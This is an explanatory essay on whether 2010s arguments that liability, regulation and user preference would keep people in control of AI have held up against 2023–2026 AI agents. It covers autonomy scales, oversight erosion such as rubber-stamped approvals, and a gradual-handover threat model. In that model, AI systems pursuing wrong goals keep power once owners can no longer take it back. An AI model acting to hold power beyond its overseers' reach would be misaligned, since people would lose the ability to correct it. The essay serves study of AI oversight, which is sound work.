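# How 2010s predictions that people would keep control of AI fared against AI agents, 2023 to 2026

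## What an AI agent is, and what it means to keep a person in control

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, clicking through websites or sending messages. Companies have released agents since 2023, and these now write software, operate ordinary computers and spend their users' money. In the 2010s, it was unclear whether people would allow this. Some people who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe expected owners to restrain AI systems because they would have to pay for any harm the systems caused (the liability objection). They also expected regulators, safety norms and other institutions to keep the systems under human direction (the regulatory objection), and customers to insist on making their own decisions (the consumer-control objection). There is now enough evidence of how people behave to check these predictions.

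The predictions mattered because they bore on how an AI disaster could begin. In the most familiar story, a powerful system gets loose and acts against its owners' wishes. The researcher Kaj Sotala included another proposed route in a list of ways that AI systems could come to act on their own. In this one, owners willingly hand over decisions to save money or trouble, until they can no longer take the power back from systems that may be pursuing the wrong goals. This could not happen if owners refused to hand over those decisions. The argument continues in a fresh dispute over "handoverism", which Mowshowitz (2026) described in *AI #196*, an issue of a weekly newsletter. The dispute is about whether people who build very powerful AI could avoid handing power to it. Evidence from today's agents bears on only one premise of the argument, that owners will refuse to hand over decisions, because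 letting an agent repair a website does not obviously make disaster more likely.

### Tools and agents

A route planner and a self-driving car may calculate the quickest route in the same way, from a map, the traffic and a destination. The planner then displays the route, which the driver can follow, ignore or leave partway, while the self-driving car drives it.

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this distinction to argue that advanced AI could remain a tool. Armstrong (2012) quotes his definitions in *Tools versus agents*. Both kinds of AI first calculate which action would do most to raise some quantity, given the data they have. A tool AI then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely effects and the other good options, while an agent AI carries out the action. Tool AI in this sense covers any system that only gives answers or advice.

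Armstrong thought tools worked very well for finding a route between towns, but expected agents to be much more useful for complex plans, especially ones that involve research and experiments. He also noted that a person who picks from a list of plans depends on the system's summary of them, since the plans themselves may be long strings of computer commands. If the summary is misleading, the person's choice provides no protection. The same weakness affects any arrangement in which a person approves an AI system's proposals.

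### How a present-day agent works

At the centre of a present-day agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Left to itself the model is a tool. What makes it an agent is the ordinary software around it, the scaffold, which gives the model tools and manages the loop between them, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. (METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.)

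Suppose an online shop is charging some customers twice, and a programmer gives the problem to a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands to write or change software. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a short piece of text that names a tool and how to use it, such as searching the code for the word "payment". The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model's next three replies may call tools to open a file, then change a line, then run the tests. If a test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the input too. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a report instead of another action, or the run hits a limit that someone set. A computer-use agent runs in the same loop, but it reads the screen of a browser or desktop and acts through clicks and keystrokes. *Measuring AI agent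 autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, cites the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

The obvious place for a person in this loop is between the model choosing an action and the scaffold executing it. The scaffold can pause there and show a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve that one action. Removing the person requires no advance in AI, because the user can turn on auto-approve and the scaffold will then execute each action without a prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows these prompts by default, and users can change the setting.

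A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens. A human on the loop watches while the agent acts by itself, and can stop it. If the person stops paying attention, an agent with a human in the loop waits for approval, while one with a human on the loop keeps acting.

### Five levels of autonomy

Most products mix the two arrangements, so a finer scale helps. Engineers have long used such scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that became a basis for regulation.

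*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a scale that suits the question of human control. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Full control throughout |
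| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan together and divide the work | Can take over the agent's work at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for the user's preferences and expertise | Can pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone except when it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves, refuses or supplies a password when the agent asks |
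| L5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | Can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

In the case of the double-charging bug, the programmer at L1 reads the complaints, finds the relevant file and asks the agent what a certain function does. The agent suggests a corrected line. The programmer accepts it, runs the tests and puts the new version live.

At L4 the programmer hands over the complaints and has said in advance that nothing goes live without approval. The agent reproduces the fault, edits the code and tests it, then presents a summary and asks to proceed. The programmer may read the changed lines carefully or may just click yes, which Feng and colleagues call "rubber stamping". They list it as an open problem at L4, along with getting an agent to recognise reliably which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

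At L5, nobody has to ask the agent to act. When a complaint arrives, the agent finds the fault, changes the code, tries again if the tests fail, and deploys the fix. The programmer can read the log afterwards or switch the agent off.

The model could be identical in all three cases. Feng and colleagues' main claim is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a very able agent can still consult its user before each step and a rather limited one can run unattended on a simple job. In practice, the going-live step seems to involve a middling level of autonomy. Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) from 1 to 10, and calls that put bug fixes into live web applications averaged 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. That risk score was among the higher averages in the sample, though it looks low.

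A single product can cover much of the scale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) placed 30 prominent agents on it using public documents, without testing the products. ChatGPT Agent, which works inside OpenAI's chat service, ranged from L2 to L4. Browser agents sat at L4 to L5. After sending a request to Perplexity's Comet, for example, a user has no easy way to steer it until it finishes. Yet *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, repeats the view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The two papers disagree mostly because they use different definitions of full autonomy. One scale in the survey reserves its top level for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight, whereas L5 requires only that the user has no part in the task at hand. The L5 definition is better for checking the 2010s predictions, because they were about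 what owners would allow.

### Four things that "control" can mean

Saying that a person is in control of an agent can mean that the person approves each action, can interrupt the agent, limits what it can access, or is responsible for the result. Writers often shift between these meanings when arguing about agents, and the evidence looks quite different depending on which one they mean.

Users who approve fewer of an agent's actions may interrupt it more. In Anthropic's data, experienced users of Claude Code ran it on full auto-approve about twice as often as new users did, and also interrupted it nearly twice as often. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, from checking each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but Anthropic sells the product, and it concedes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Unlike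 approval, interruption works only if somebody notices in time and the action can be undone. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, but none for four others that act on their own.

Limiting what an agent can reach works even when nobody is watching. An agent confined to a test copy of the shop can run all night unsupervised without charging any customer twice, while an agent with access to the real payment system could do damage between two approvals. Feng and colleagues call this reach "agency" and distinguish it from autonomy. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency but high autonomy, because it may run continuously in the background without supervision. Developers usually restrict agents with permissions, which close off particular tools or files, and sandboxes, which seal the agent inside an isolated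 computing environment. Staufer and colleagues found sandboxing or similar isolation documented for only 9 of the 30 agents. Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. However, Claude made those classifications, and in Anthropic's own checks it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

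Answering for the result is a matter of law and reputation, so no software setting removes it. The shop that turned off every permission prompt may still owe its customers their money. It is harder to say who else is liable, because the developer, which makes the AI system, is often a different party from the deployer, the person or organisation that uses it. Staufer and colleagues describe the agents that businesses build on platforms such as HubSpot's as joint products in which neither side fully controls or sees the other's contribution. According to the liability objection, the meanings of control are connected because people who must answer for the result will insist on approving the agent's actions, or at least on narrowing its reach, though they might equally buy insurance.

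### How much agents can do alone

How well the predictions can be tested depends on how capable agents are. If an agent cannot do the job, an owner's refusal to give it autonomy is no evidence about whether liability, regulation or a love of being in charge leads people to keep control.

METR's measure is the time horizon. Its researchers pay skilled people to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, time them, and then run an AI agent on the same tasks. They fit a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time t rises, roughly

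chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success declines. At t = h the chance is one half, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of a task in human hours. It does not measure how long the agent runs, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes and found that it had been doubling roughly every seven months. By April 2026, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with wide error bars (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR added harder tasks because its older ones could not reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours. On the new tasks with checkable answers, *AI R&D-relevant model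 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their exact level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The models also did worse on the tasks METR included that call for judgement. When AI models designed evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

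Figures from inside the AI companies are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that by October 2026 agents succeeded alone on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests that agents have even odds of success on tasks of perhaps two or three hours, far short of 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) applied a stricter standard of 80% success and got task lengths of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The gap is partly because METR times people who are new to the material, while a company's own staff would be quicker, and partly because real work is messier than a benchmark.

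Even so, people seem to give agents less independence than the agents could use. When METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures measure different things, but still concludes that models can handle more independence than people give them. An owner who still approves every step of well-specified software work with checkable results in late 2026 does so mostly by choice. The agent's shortcomings may be enough to explain step-by-step approval when the work depends on judgement.

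## The 2010s case that law, institutions and owners would limit AI autonomy

Few of the people whose work underlies the three objections were trying to predict how owners would treat AI agents. Legal scholars were worried about driverless cars, and a psychologist was responding to predictions of catastrophe. Each objection is therefore partly a reconstruction, and in places the author's own claim is weaker than the objection or supports the opposite conclusion.

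Each objection also has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, people will withhold autonomy from AI systems that are able to use it, which would rule out the willing handover that could lead to disaster. In the weak form, people will grant autonomy late, or only where mistakes do little harm, which would delay the handover or keep it out of some areas.

### Liability

Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, explained how liability could hold back autonomous cars. In a US government study of 5,471 crashes, the main cause was the driver in 5,096 cases and the vehicle in only 130. Without a driver, most of the remaining crashes would look like failures of the machine. The manufacturer could then pay more than before, even though the roads had become much safer.

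For example, suppose driverless cars prevented 80% of those crashes and courts blamed the manufacturer for half of the rest. The manufacturer would be blamed for about 550 crashes, over four times the 130 that investigators attributed to the vehicle.

Marchant and Lindor expected that a manufacturer would fail if it defended itself by pointing to all the crashes its cars had prevented. To prove a design defective under US law, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. So the court compares the car that crashed with a slightly better version of the same car, not with the human driver it replaced. After a crash, an expert can nearly always describe a software change that would have prevented it, and the cost of that change will look small next to a death. General Motors had already argued overall safety when people sued over its pickup trucks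 with fuel tanks outside the frame, and a jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages.

Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, thought that manufacturers might even pay for crashes that their cars did not cause. Self-driving cars can see in the dark and react faster than people, so they could perhaps avoid almost any collision, and a lawyer can argue that they should have. In 2017 a motorcyclist ran into a self-driving General Motors car in San Francisco. The police report blamed only the motorcyclist, but General Motors settled the lawsuit for an unknown sum, and the motorcyclist's lawyer said the client was satisfied. This one settlement is limited evidence, since companies often settle weak claims to avoid the cost of a trial. Marchant and Bazzi considered manufacturers' fear of liability justified, and one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment.

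This is a strong case that liability can deter a company from selling an autonomous machine, but a much weaker case that it will deter an owner from using one. Marchant and Lindor expected the person in a fully driverless car to bear almost no blame for a crash, except perhaps for ignoring the instructions or failing to use an override. An owner in that position has less reason to keep control. In 1949, however, a US court blamed the pilot for a collision caused by an aeroplane on autopilot, because whoever is in charge of such a plane must keep a lookout. A rule like that gives owners good reason to keep watching. The liability objection therefore depends on whether the law holds the developer or the deployer liable, and the driverless-car literature mostly covers the developer.

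Marchant and Lindor, who explained the deterrent best, also regarded it as a problem to fix, because they expected driverless cars to save lives. They noted that Congress had already protected nuclear power (1957), childhood vaccines (1986) and small aircraft (1994) from lawsuits. If liability did block a useful machine, legislators might well remove the liability, which counts against the strong form of the objection.

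In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala expected businesses to hand more and more power to AI systems. Sotala nonetheless accepted that the danger of a malfunction would limit how far large, established companies went, though start-ups might see an opening. Because this point covers any large loss to the company, whether or not anyone sues, it is broader than the liability objection and harder to test separately from ordinary business caution.

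### Safety norms and institutions

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the broadest case that society would keep control of AI. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he argued that norms and institutions influence how people use technology more than the technology itself does. Rich democracies, for example, have long been able to put a government camera in every bar and bedroom but have not done so.

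Over the twentieth century, governments and engineers studied accident statistics and responded with regulations, safety devices and design changes. Death rates from accidents in industry, in the home and in transport fell by more than 95% from their peaks. Pinker expected AI to follow the same pattern, with engineers developing it bit by bit, testing it before use and continually adjusting it for safety. He thought that people who warned of disaster ignored this history and wrote as if engineers would one morning give "total control of the physical world to untested machines".

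The safety record is impressive, and it covers many technologies that made their owners a lot of money. But a safer machine is not necessarily under closer human direction. A fuse makes a house safer by cutting the current automatically. If an autonomous system had fewer accidents than a person, a society obsessed with safety might insist on using it. The feedback Pinker describes also starts with accidents, so it is consistent with people releasing a machine, seeing the harm and then restricting it. That supports the weak form of the regulatory objection better than the strong one.

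Almost anyone would agree with Pinker that engineers will not hand total control to untested machines. His claim does not address whether they would give a tested machine more limited access, such as the password to a company's payment system. The essay was a reply to stories about an AI so powerful that it could turn the reachable universe into paper clips, and Pinker's remedy for a malevolent "Doomsday Computer" was not to build one.

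The economist Robin Hanson is often cited in this debate as expecting the legal order to contain AI. According to *Can't we limit damage from AI systems*, an explainer on AI safety, Hanson has argued that competition and liability will limit harm from AI systems much as they limit harm from companies. In the explainer's example, a household robot stabs its owner instead of loading the dishwasher. The family sues and buys another brand next time, so manufacturers gradually learn to make safer robots.

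Hanson's best-known argument from 2019, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, answered the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that people would slowly lose control of a society run by AI systems pursuing easily measured goals. Hanson treated this as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent to do something but cannot see everything the agent knows and does. The agent can use this advantage to earn more than the job would otherwise pay, or the principal can end up with worse results.

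Hanson claimed that the large literature on the principal-agent problem does not show that cleverer agents make it worse. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, which is as clever as an agent can be, and the losses in those models are still modest. Hanson suggested imagining a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom. It is far from obvious that more capable candidates would leave the child worse off.

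None of this predicts that owners will withhold autonomy. If anything, it is a reason to grant it, since the child monarch does best by hiring able ministers and letting them work. Hanson adds to the regulatory objection an expectation that familiar arrangements will keep the losses from delegation tolerable. The weak point is that those arrangements might no longer work. Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that nobody can count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. Most principal-agent models assume that courts can enforce the contract and that the principal knows every action open to the agent, but both assumptions are in dispute here. Hanson also listed conditions that make the problem worse, including hidden actions and agents that can easily coordinate. Thousands of copies of one AI model might meet both. Evidence about how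 much autonomy owners grant cannot settle this argument, because Hanson and Christiano disagreed about what happens after owners grant it.

### The wish to stay in charge

Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents came from his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He observed that every software application he knew of either worked as a tool or could easily do so. IBM's Watson, which had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead display its best answers with a score for each and let a person choose. He saw no reason why much more advanced AI could not work the same way.

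In 2011 the investor Jaan Tallinn suggested to Karnofsky that a simple main loop around such a tool would be enough to turn it into an agent, and Karnofsky agreed that it probably would. Today's scaffolds are loops of roughly this kind. So AI would remain a tool only if people chose to keep it that way. Karnofsky thought they might do so out of prudence. In his view, a programmer who released a very powerful AI as an agent in order to gain power would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety because of shortsighted greed. This is a judgement about what careful people do, and the claim that customers will insist on making their own decisions is an inference from it.

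The engineer Eric Drexler came closer to predicting which decisions people would keep. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to arrive as a wide range of services, each performing a bounded task such as translation or engineering design, and saw little to gain from building one general agent to do everything. He expected competition to push people to give machines direct control of tactical decisions where speed matters greatly, as in missile defence or financial trading. Strategic decisions are less urgent, the stakes are higher and it is often unclear what counts as a good result, so he expected senior decision makers to keep authority over them.

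The argument is that people would lose little by keeping the highest decisions for themselves. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a person who picks from its list loses very little quality. They don't need to lose much speed either. A plan that people approve slowly can allow for very fast responses, as US nuclear strategy does, and someone in a hurry can glance down the list and choose by instinct. Handing over the highest decisions would therefore bring small benefits and growing risks, at least until people were highly confident that the system would choose as they wished.

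Drexler's account of why people might keep their seats on a board of directors is persuasive, but it allows AI a great deal of autonomy below board level. A company that decides what to build and leaves its coding agents to work all night is doing what Drexler expected. The prediction is also hard to refute, because people can call almost any decision tactical once they have handed it to an AI. Armstrong's worry about misleading summaries also applies to Drexler's lists of options.

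Psychology experiments gave some support to the idea that people dislike handing decisions to machines. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments in which participants could earn money from accurate forecasts. Participants first watched forecasts by a statistical model, a person, both or neither, then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model forecast, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

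In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers looked for a way to overcome this reluctance. In one experiment, participants forecast school students' scores on a standardised test and chose between using a model and relying entirely on their own judgement. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. Participants were much more likely to choose a model they could adjust than one they couldn't, even when the adjustments were severely limited.

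Together, the experiments count against the strong form of the consumer-control objection. Participants wanted some control, but a small amount was enough to get most of them to accept the model. If the same holds for AI agents, a stop button or an occasional request for approval might satisfy a user who has handed over nearly all of the work. It may not hold, because the participants were making forecasts for small sums and the model saved them little effort. An agent that does a tedious afternoon's work gives users a much stronger reason to give up control.

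Surveys of drivers gave similar results. In 2016 Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan asked 618 American drivers how much automation they wanted in their own car. About 46% wanted no self-driving at all, 39% wanted a partly self-driving car and fewer than 16% wanted a completely self-driving one. About 95% wanted a steering wheel and pedals even in a completely self-driving car. A driver could have a steering wheel and leave it untouched for months, so this answer does not show that drivers would refuse to give up control. The drivers were also imagining a product they had never used. Marchant and Bazzi noted that, as late as 2020, the most automated cars on sale in the United States still needed a driver to supervise them.

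### The 2025 restatement

By 2025 AI agents were on sale, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had gathered much of the sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expected AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work before electric power made them much more productive, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. On autonomy, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption is slowest where errors have the worst consequences.

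Their evidence includes a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that complex models fail in ways that testing does not reveal. A tool from the health-records company Epic appeared to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, quite accurately in testing, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing partly reflected what doctors already knew.

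The same constraint slowed driverless cars over a longer period. Better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data, which improved the software. A game-playing program can repeat that cycle millions of times in a few hours, but with cars the process took more than two decades because developers could not safely expand each round of testing very far beyond the last.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected control to come from audits, monitoring, restricted access and systems that stop automatically when something goes wrong, rather than from people approving every action. They thought that requiring approval each time would destroy much of the benefit of automation, so that the person would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a competitor with a less safe system. On this view, which differs greatly from the strong consumer-control objection, an agent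 that runs without permission prompts could still be under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought that market pressure would do the most to keep AI under control, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and that regulation should help. They again used driverless cars as their example. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, was ahead, while Uber had sold its self-driving unit after a poor safety record and Cruise had lost its licence and was closing. They believed that safety partly explained these outcomes. It probably did, but they were comparing only four companies, in an industry where failures can kill people in public. A business whose agent sends clumsy emails faces much less pressure. They also left military AI out of their analysis, though competitive pressure might be hardest to resist there.

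Later figures fit the idea of uneven adoption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnosis in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Even a five-year delay is short compared with the decades described in *AI as Normal Technology*.

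It is also unclear how many decisions people would still make in the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most of a company's big decisions. If that reading is fair, even a leading sceptic does not share Drexler's confidence that people will meaningfully keep making the strategic choices.

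### What each objection predicts

Most of these writers were not thinking about anything like a coding agent. Drexler wrote about superintelligent systems, and Karnofsky and Pinker were answering people who feared them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away. The exceptions were the writers on driverless cars, who had a real product in mind.

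This makes today's agents an imperfect test. People may let an agent book a flight but refuse to let a far more powerful system run an airline, because the stakes are higher. But a more powerful system would also be more useful and might have a longer record of good behaviour, so people might be more willing to accept it. Today's agents can still test whether the three motives restrain people at all when autonomy is useful and available.

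| Objection | Strong prediction: autonomy is withheld | Weak prediction: autonomy is delayed or confined |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Companies that would pay for an agent's mistakes do not let it act without approval | They let it act late, where mistakes are cheap, or once someone else carries the risk |
| Regulatory | Regulators and safety norms keep a person in charge of every consequential action | Rules slow autonomous systems down and require a person in certain fields, such as medicine |
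| Consumer-control | Users refuse autonomous agents or turn the autonomy off | Users keep a veto and the decisions they care about, and delegate the rest |

The strong predictions are easy to check and easy to get wrong, while the weak ones, which predict a delay without giving a date, are almost impossible to disprove. A fair test has to count the delay from when agents could do the job reasonably well. It also has to look at which limits people place on agents. If liability holds companies back, they should restrict agents most where they would have to pay for the damage, and loosen the restrictions when an insurer or a supplier agrees to pay instead. If users simply like being in charge, they should keep approving actions themselves even when mistakes are harmless and easy to undo.

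## The opposing case that competition would reward handing over control

Other writers expected owners to give up control willingly, because an AI system that waits for a person's approval is slower and more expensive than one that acts immediately. They thought that even if lawsuits, regulation and people's own preferences held some owners back, competitors who accepted the risk would take their customers.

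Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, made this case while reviewing proposals for keeping very capable AI safe. One proposal was an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, much like Karnofsky's tool AI. They thought its owners would be tempted to turn it into an agent because an agent would be far more effective. Their main example was high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. They expected autonomous systems to take over in any broad field where the stakes are high, rivals compete and speed matters. Once some competitors hand decisions to machines, the rest may have little choice but to do the same.

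Sotala and Yampolskiy included corporate management among these fields, so they differ from Drexler most clearly about the top of a company.

In the 2016 post, Sotala expected the pressure to hand over control to appear while AI systems were still narrow and to grow as they became more general, so today's agents are a fair early test of that prediction. Sotala conceded that established companies would hold back, but this is consistent with the argument because a start-up can take the risk first and force its larger rivals to follow. A start-up with little money also has little to lose in a lawsuit.

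Neither text measures how strong this pressure is compared with caution. Sotala and Yampolskiy listed regulation and oracles among the most promising proposals for the medium term, so they did not consider the handover inevitable.

### Knight Capital

Sotala cited Knight Capital as evidence that companies will accept large risks to automate. A software fault cost the American trading firm $440 million in 2012, but companies continued to trust algorithms with enormous sums.

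According to the US stock-market regulator, the SEC (2013), Knight had incorrectly installed new code in the program that sent its customers' orders to the market. On 1 August 2012 the program could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The loss brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

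Automated trading continued, and the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading*, updated in April 2016, put high-frequency trading at roughly 55% of trading volume in US shares. It quotes a working definition in which algorithms handle each transaction "without human direction". The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may worsen periods of stress.

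The regulator's response is also informative. The SEC faulted Knight largely for lacking automatic safeguards, such as a check that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. None of the charges was that a person should have approved the trades. Regulators can evidently tighten control over a machine and still leave people out of its individual decisions. Watching the machine did not help Knight much either. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. (Knight had not designed the emails as alerts.)

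Knight is weaker evidence about liability, because the firm lost its own money and the $12 million penalty was less than 3% of the loss. The case shows that companies will risk their own capital on an autonomous system, but not that they will risk having to compensate other people. Trading is also close to the best case for Sotala's argument, because a high-frequency trading firm can't do business if it is slow.

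### The cost of waiting for a person

The independent researcher Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, extended the argument from trading to almost any process that includes a person. Gwern relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the slowest remaining part takes up most of the time.

Suppose a job takes 60 minutes, 30 for machine work and 30 for human review. If the machine becomes ten times faster, its part takes 3 minutes and the whole job takes 33. Further improvements to the machine can save at most those 3 minutes. Dropping the review would cut the job from 33 minutes to 3.

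In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the machine's share of the original time and s is how many times faster the machine becomes. With p = 0.5 and s = 10 the job becomes 1.8 times faster, and no machine, however fast, can make it more than twice as fast while the review remains.

The reward for removing the person therefore grows as the machine improves. Dropping the review would have made the job twice as fast with the original machine, but it makes the job eleven times as fast with the faster one. Gwern concluded that an owner might reasonably replace the person with an AI even if it was worse in many other respects.

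Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, applied the same reasoning to companies that use AI agents to develop AI. They cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Taken at face value, this means an infinitely fast model would make those sessions only 1.25 times faster, while removing the waiting would make them five times faster. The fivefold figure probably overstates the gain, since an idle session costs little and its user may be busy with something else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Yet Pistillo and colleagues found that people at these companies still make the most important go/no-go decisions,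 as Drexler would have expected.

The speed calculation leaves out the value of the review. Suppose the review catches one serious mistake in every hundred jobs. Dropping it saves 50 hours of a person's time per hundred jobs, so if faster delivery brings in no extra money, the owner gains only if the mistake costs less than the reviewer's pay for those hours. A typing error on a web page costs far less than that, but charging a thousand customers twice could cost far more. Liability raises the cost of a mistake. A company facing competition could therefore drop the review for one kind of job and keep it for another.

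Owners can also keep human review for only some jobs. If the person checks one job in ten, the average job takes 6 minutes, so the owner still gets most of the gain in speed.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) offers another reason why people might stay in the loop. It also uses Amdahl's law, but in its model the slow part is human thought about whatever is new in a task, which extra agents do not speed up. If the model is right, companies will use agents to get through more routine work but will still need people for the unfamiliar parts. This conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, and the paper's simulations only illustrate it.

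### When the person stays but stops deciding

Owners can also lose control without removing people from decisions. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that people who are "technically kept in the loop" may lack the time, motivation or confidence to check an AI's advice. As doctors came to trust APACHE, a program that advised them, they could begin to follow its recommendations routinely and find it harder to challenge them. Fear of blame may make this worse, because people can avoid personal responsibility for a mistake by following the machine. Liability could therefore encourage people to obey an AI system, which would undermine the liability objection.

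Gwern's example was advanced chess, in which each player is a person working with a chess program. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the people mostly picked from moves the program suggested. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, even slips of the mouse, and people now mainly prepare the openings. Chess players could soon see from their results that human intervention was doing harm. Most businesses get much less clear feedback, so they could easily keep a useless human reviewer or remove a useful one.

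More recent papers give reasons to expect reviewers to get worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long-term use of AI wears down the skills people need to oversee it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests tire people until they approve by reflex.

### Learning by acting

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat will learn more from another cat than from another dog, so it does better if it can choose its next image. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that never appeared in the human games. An agent can always limit itself to giving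 advice, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool.

This is a good argument for training AI systems by letting them act, but a weaker one for letting them act unsupervised on a customer's behalf. AlphaGo learned in practice games, and a person could still have placed its stones on the board. A company can train a coding agent in a sealed test environment and then sell it with permission prompts turned on. The owner would lose only what the agent could have learned from unsupervised work. The prediction that owners will hand over control therefore depends mainly on cost and speed.

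Gwern conceded that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing together "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs". This is a large concession, because the weak forms of the objections predict roughly that adoption will slow, and the strong forms predict that it will stop. Gwern added that there would always be pressure to adopt agents, which may be true but is compatible with any length of delay.

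### RAND's estimate of the reward

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated how much a whole economy might gain from autonomous AI. The model compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI agents also work and do research by themselves, and can multiply. Output in Agent World is

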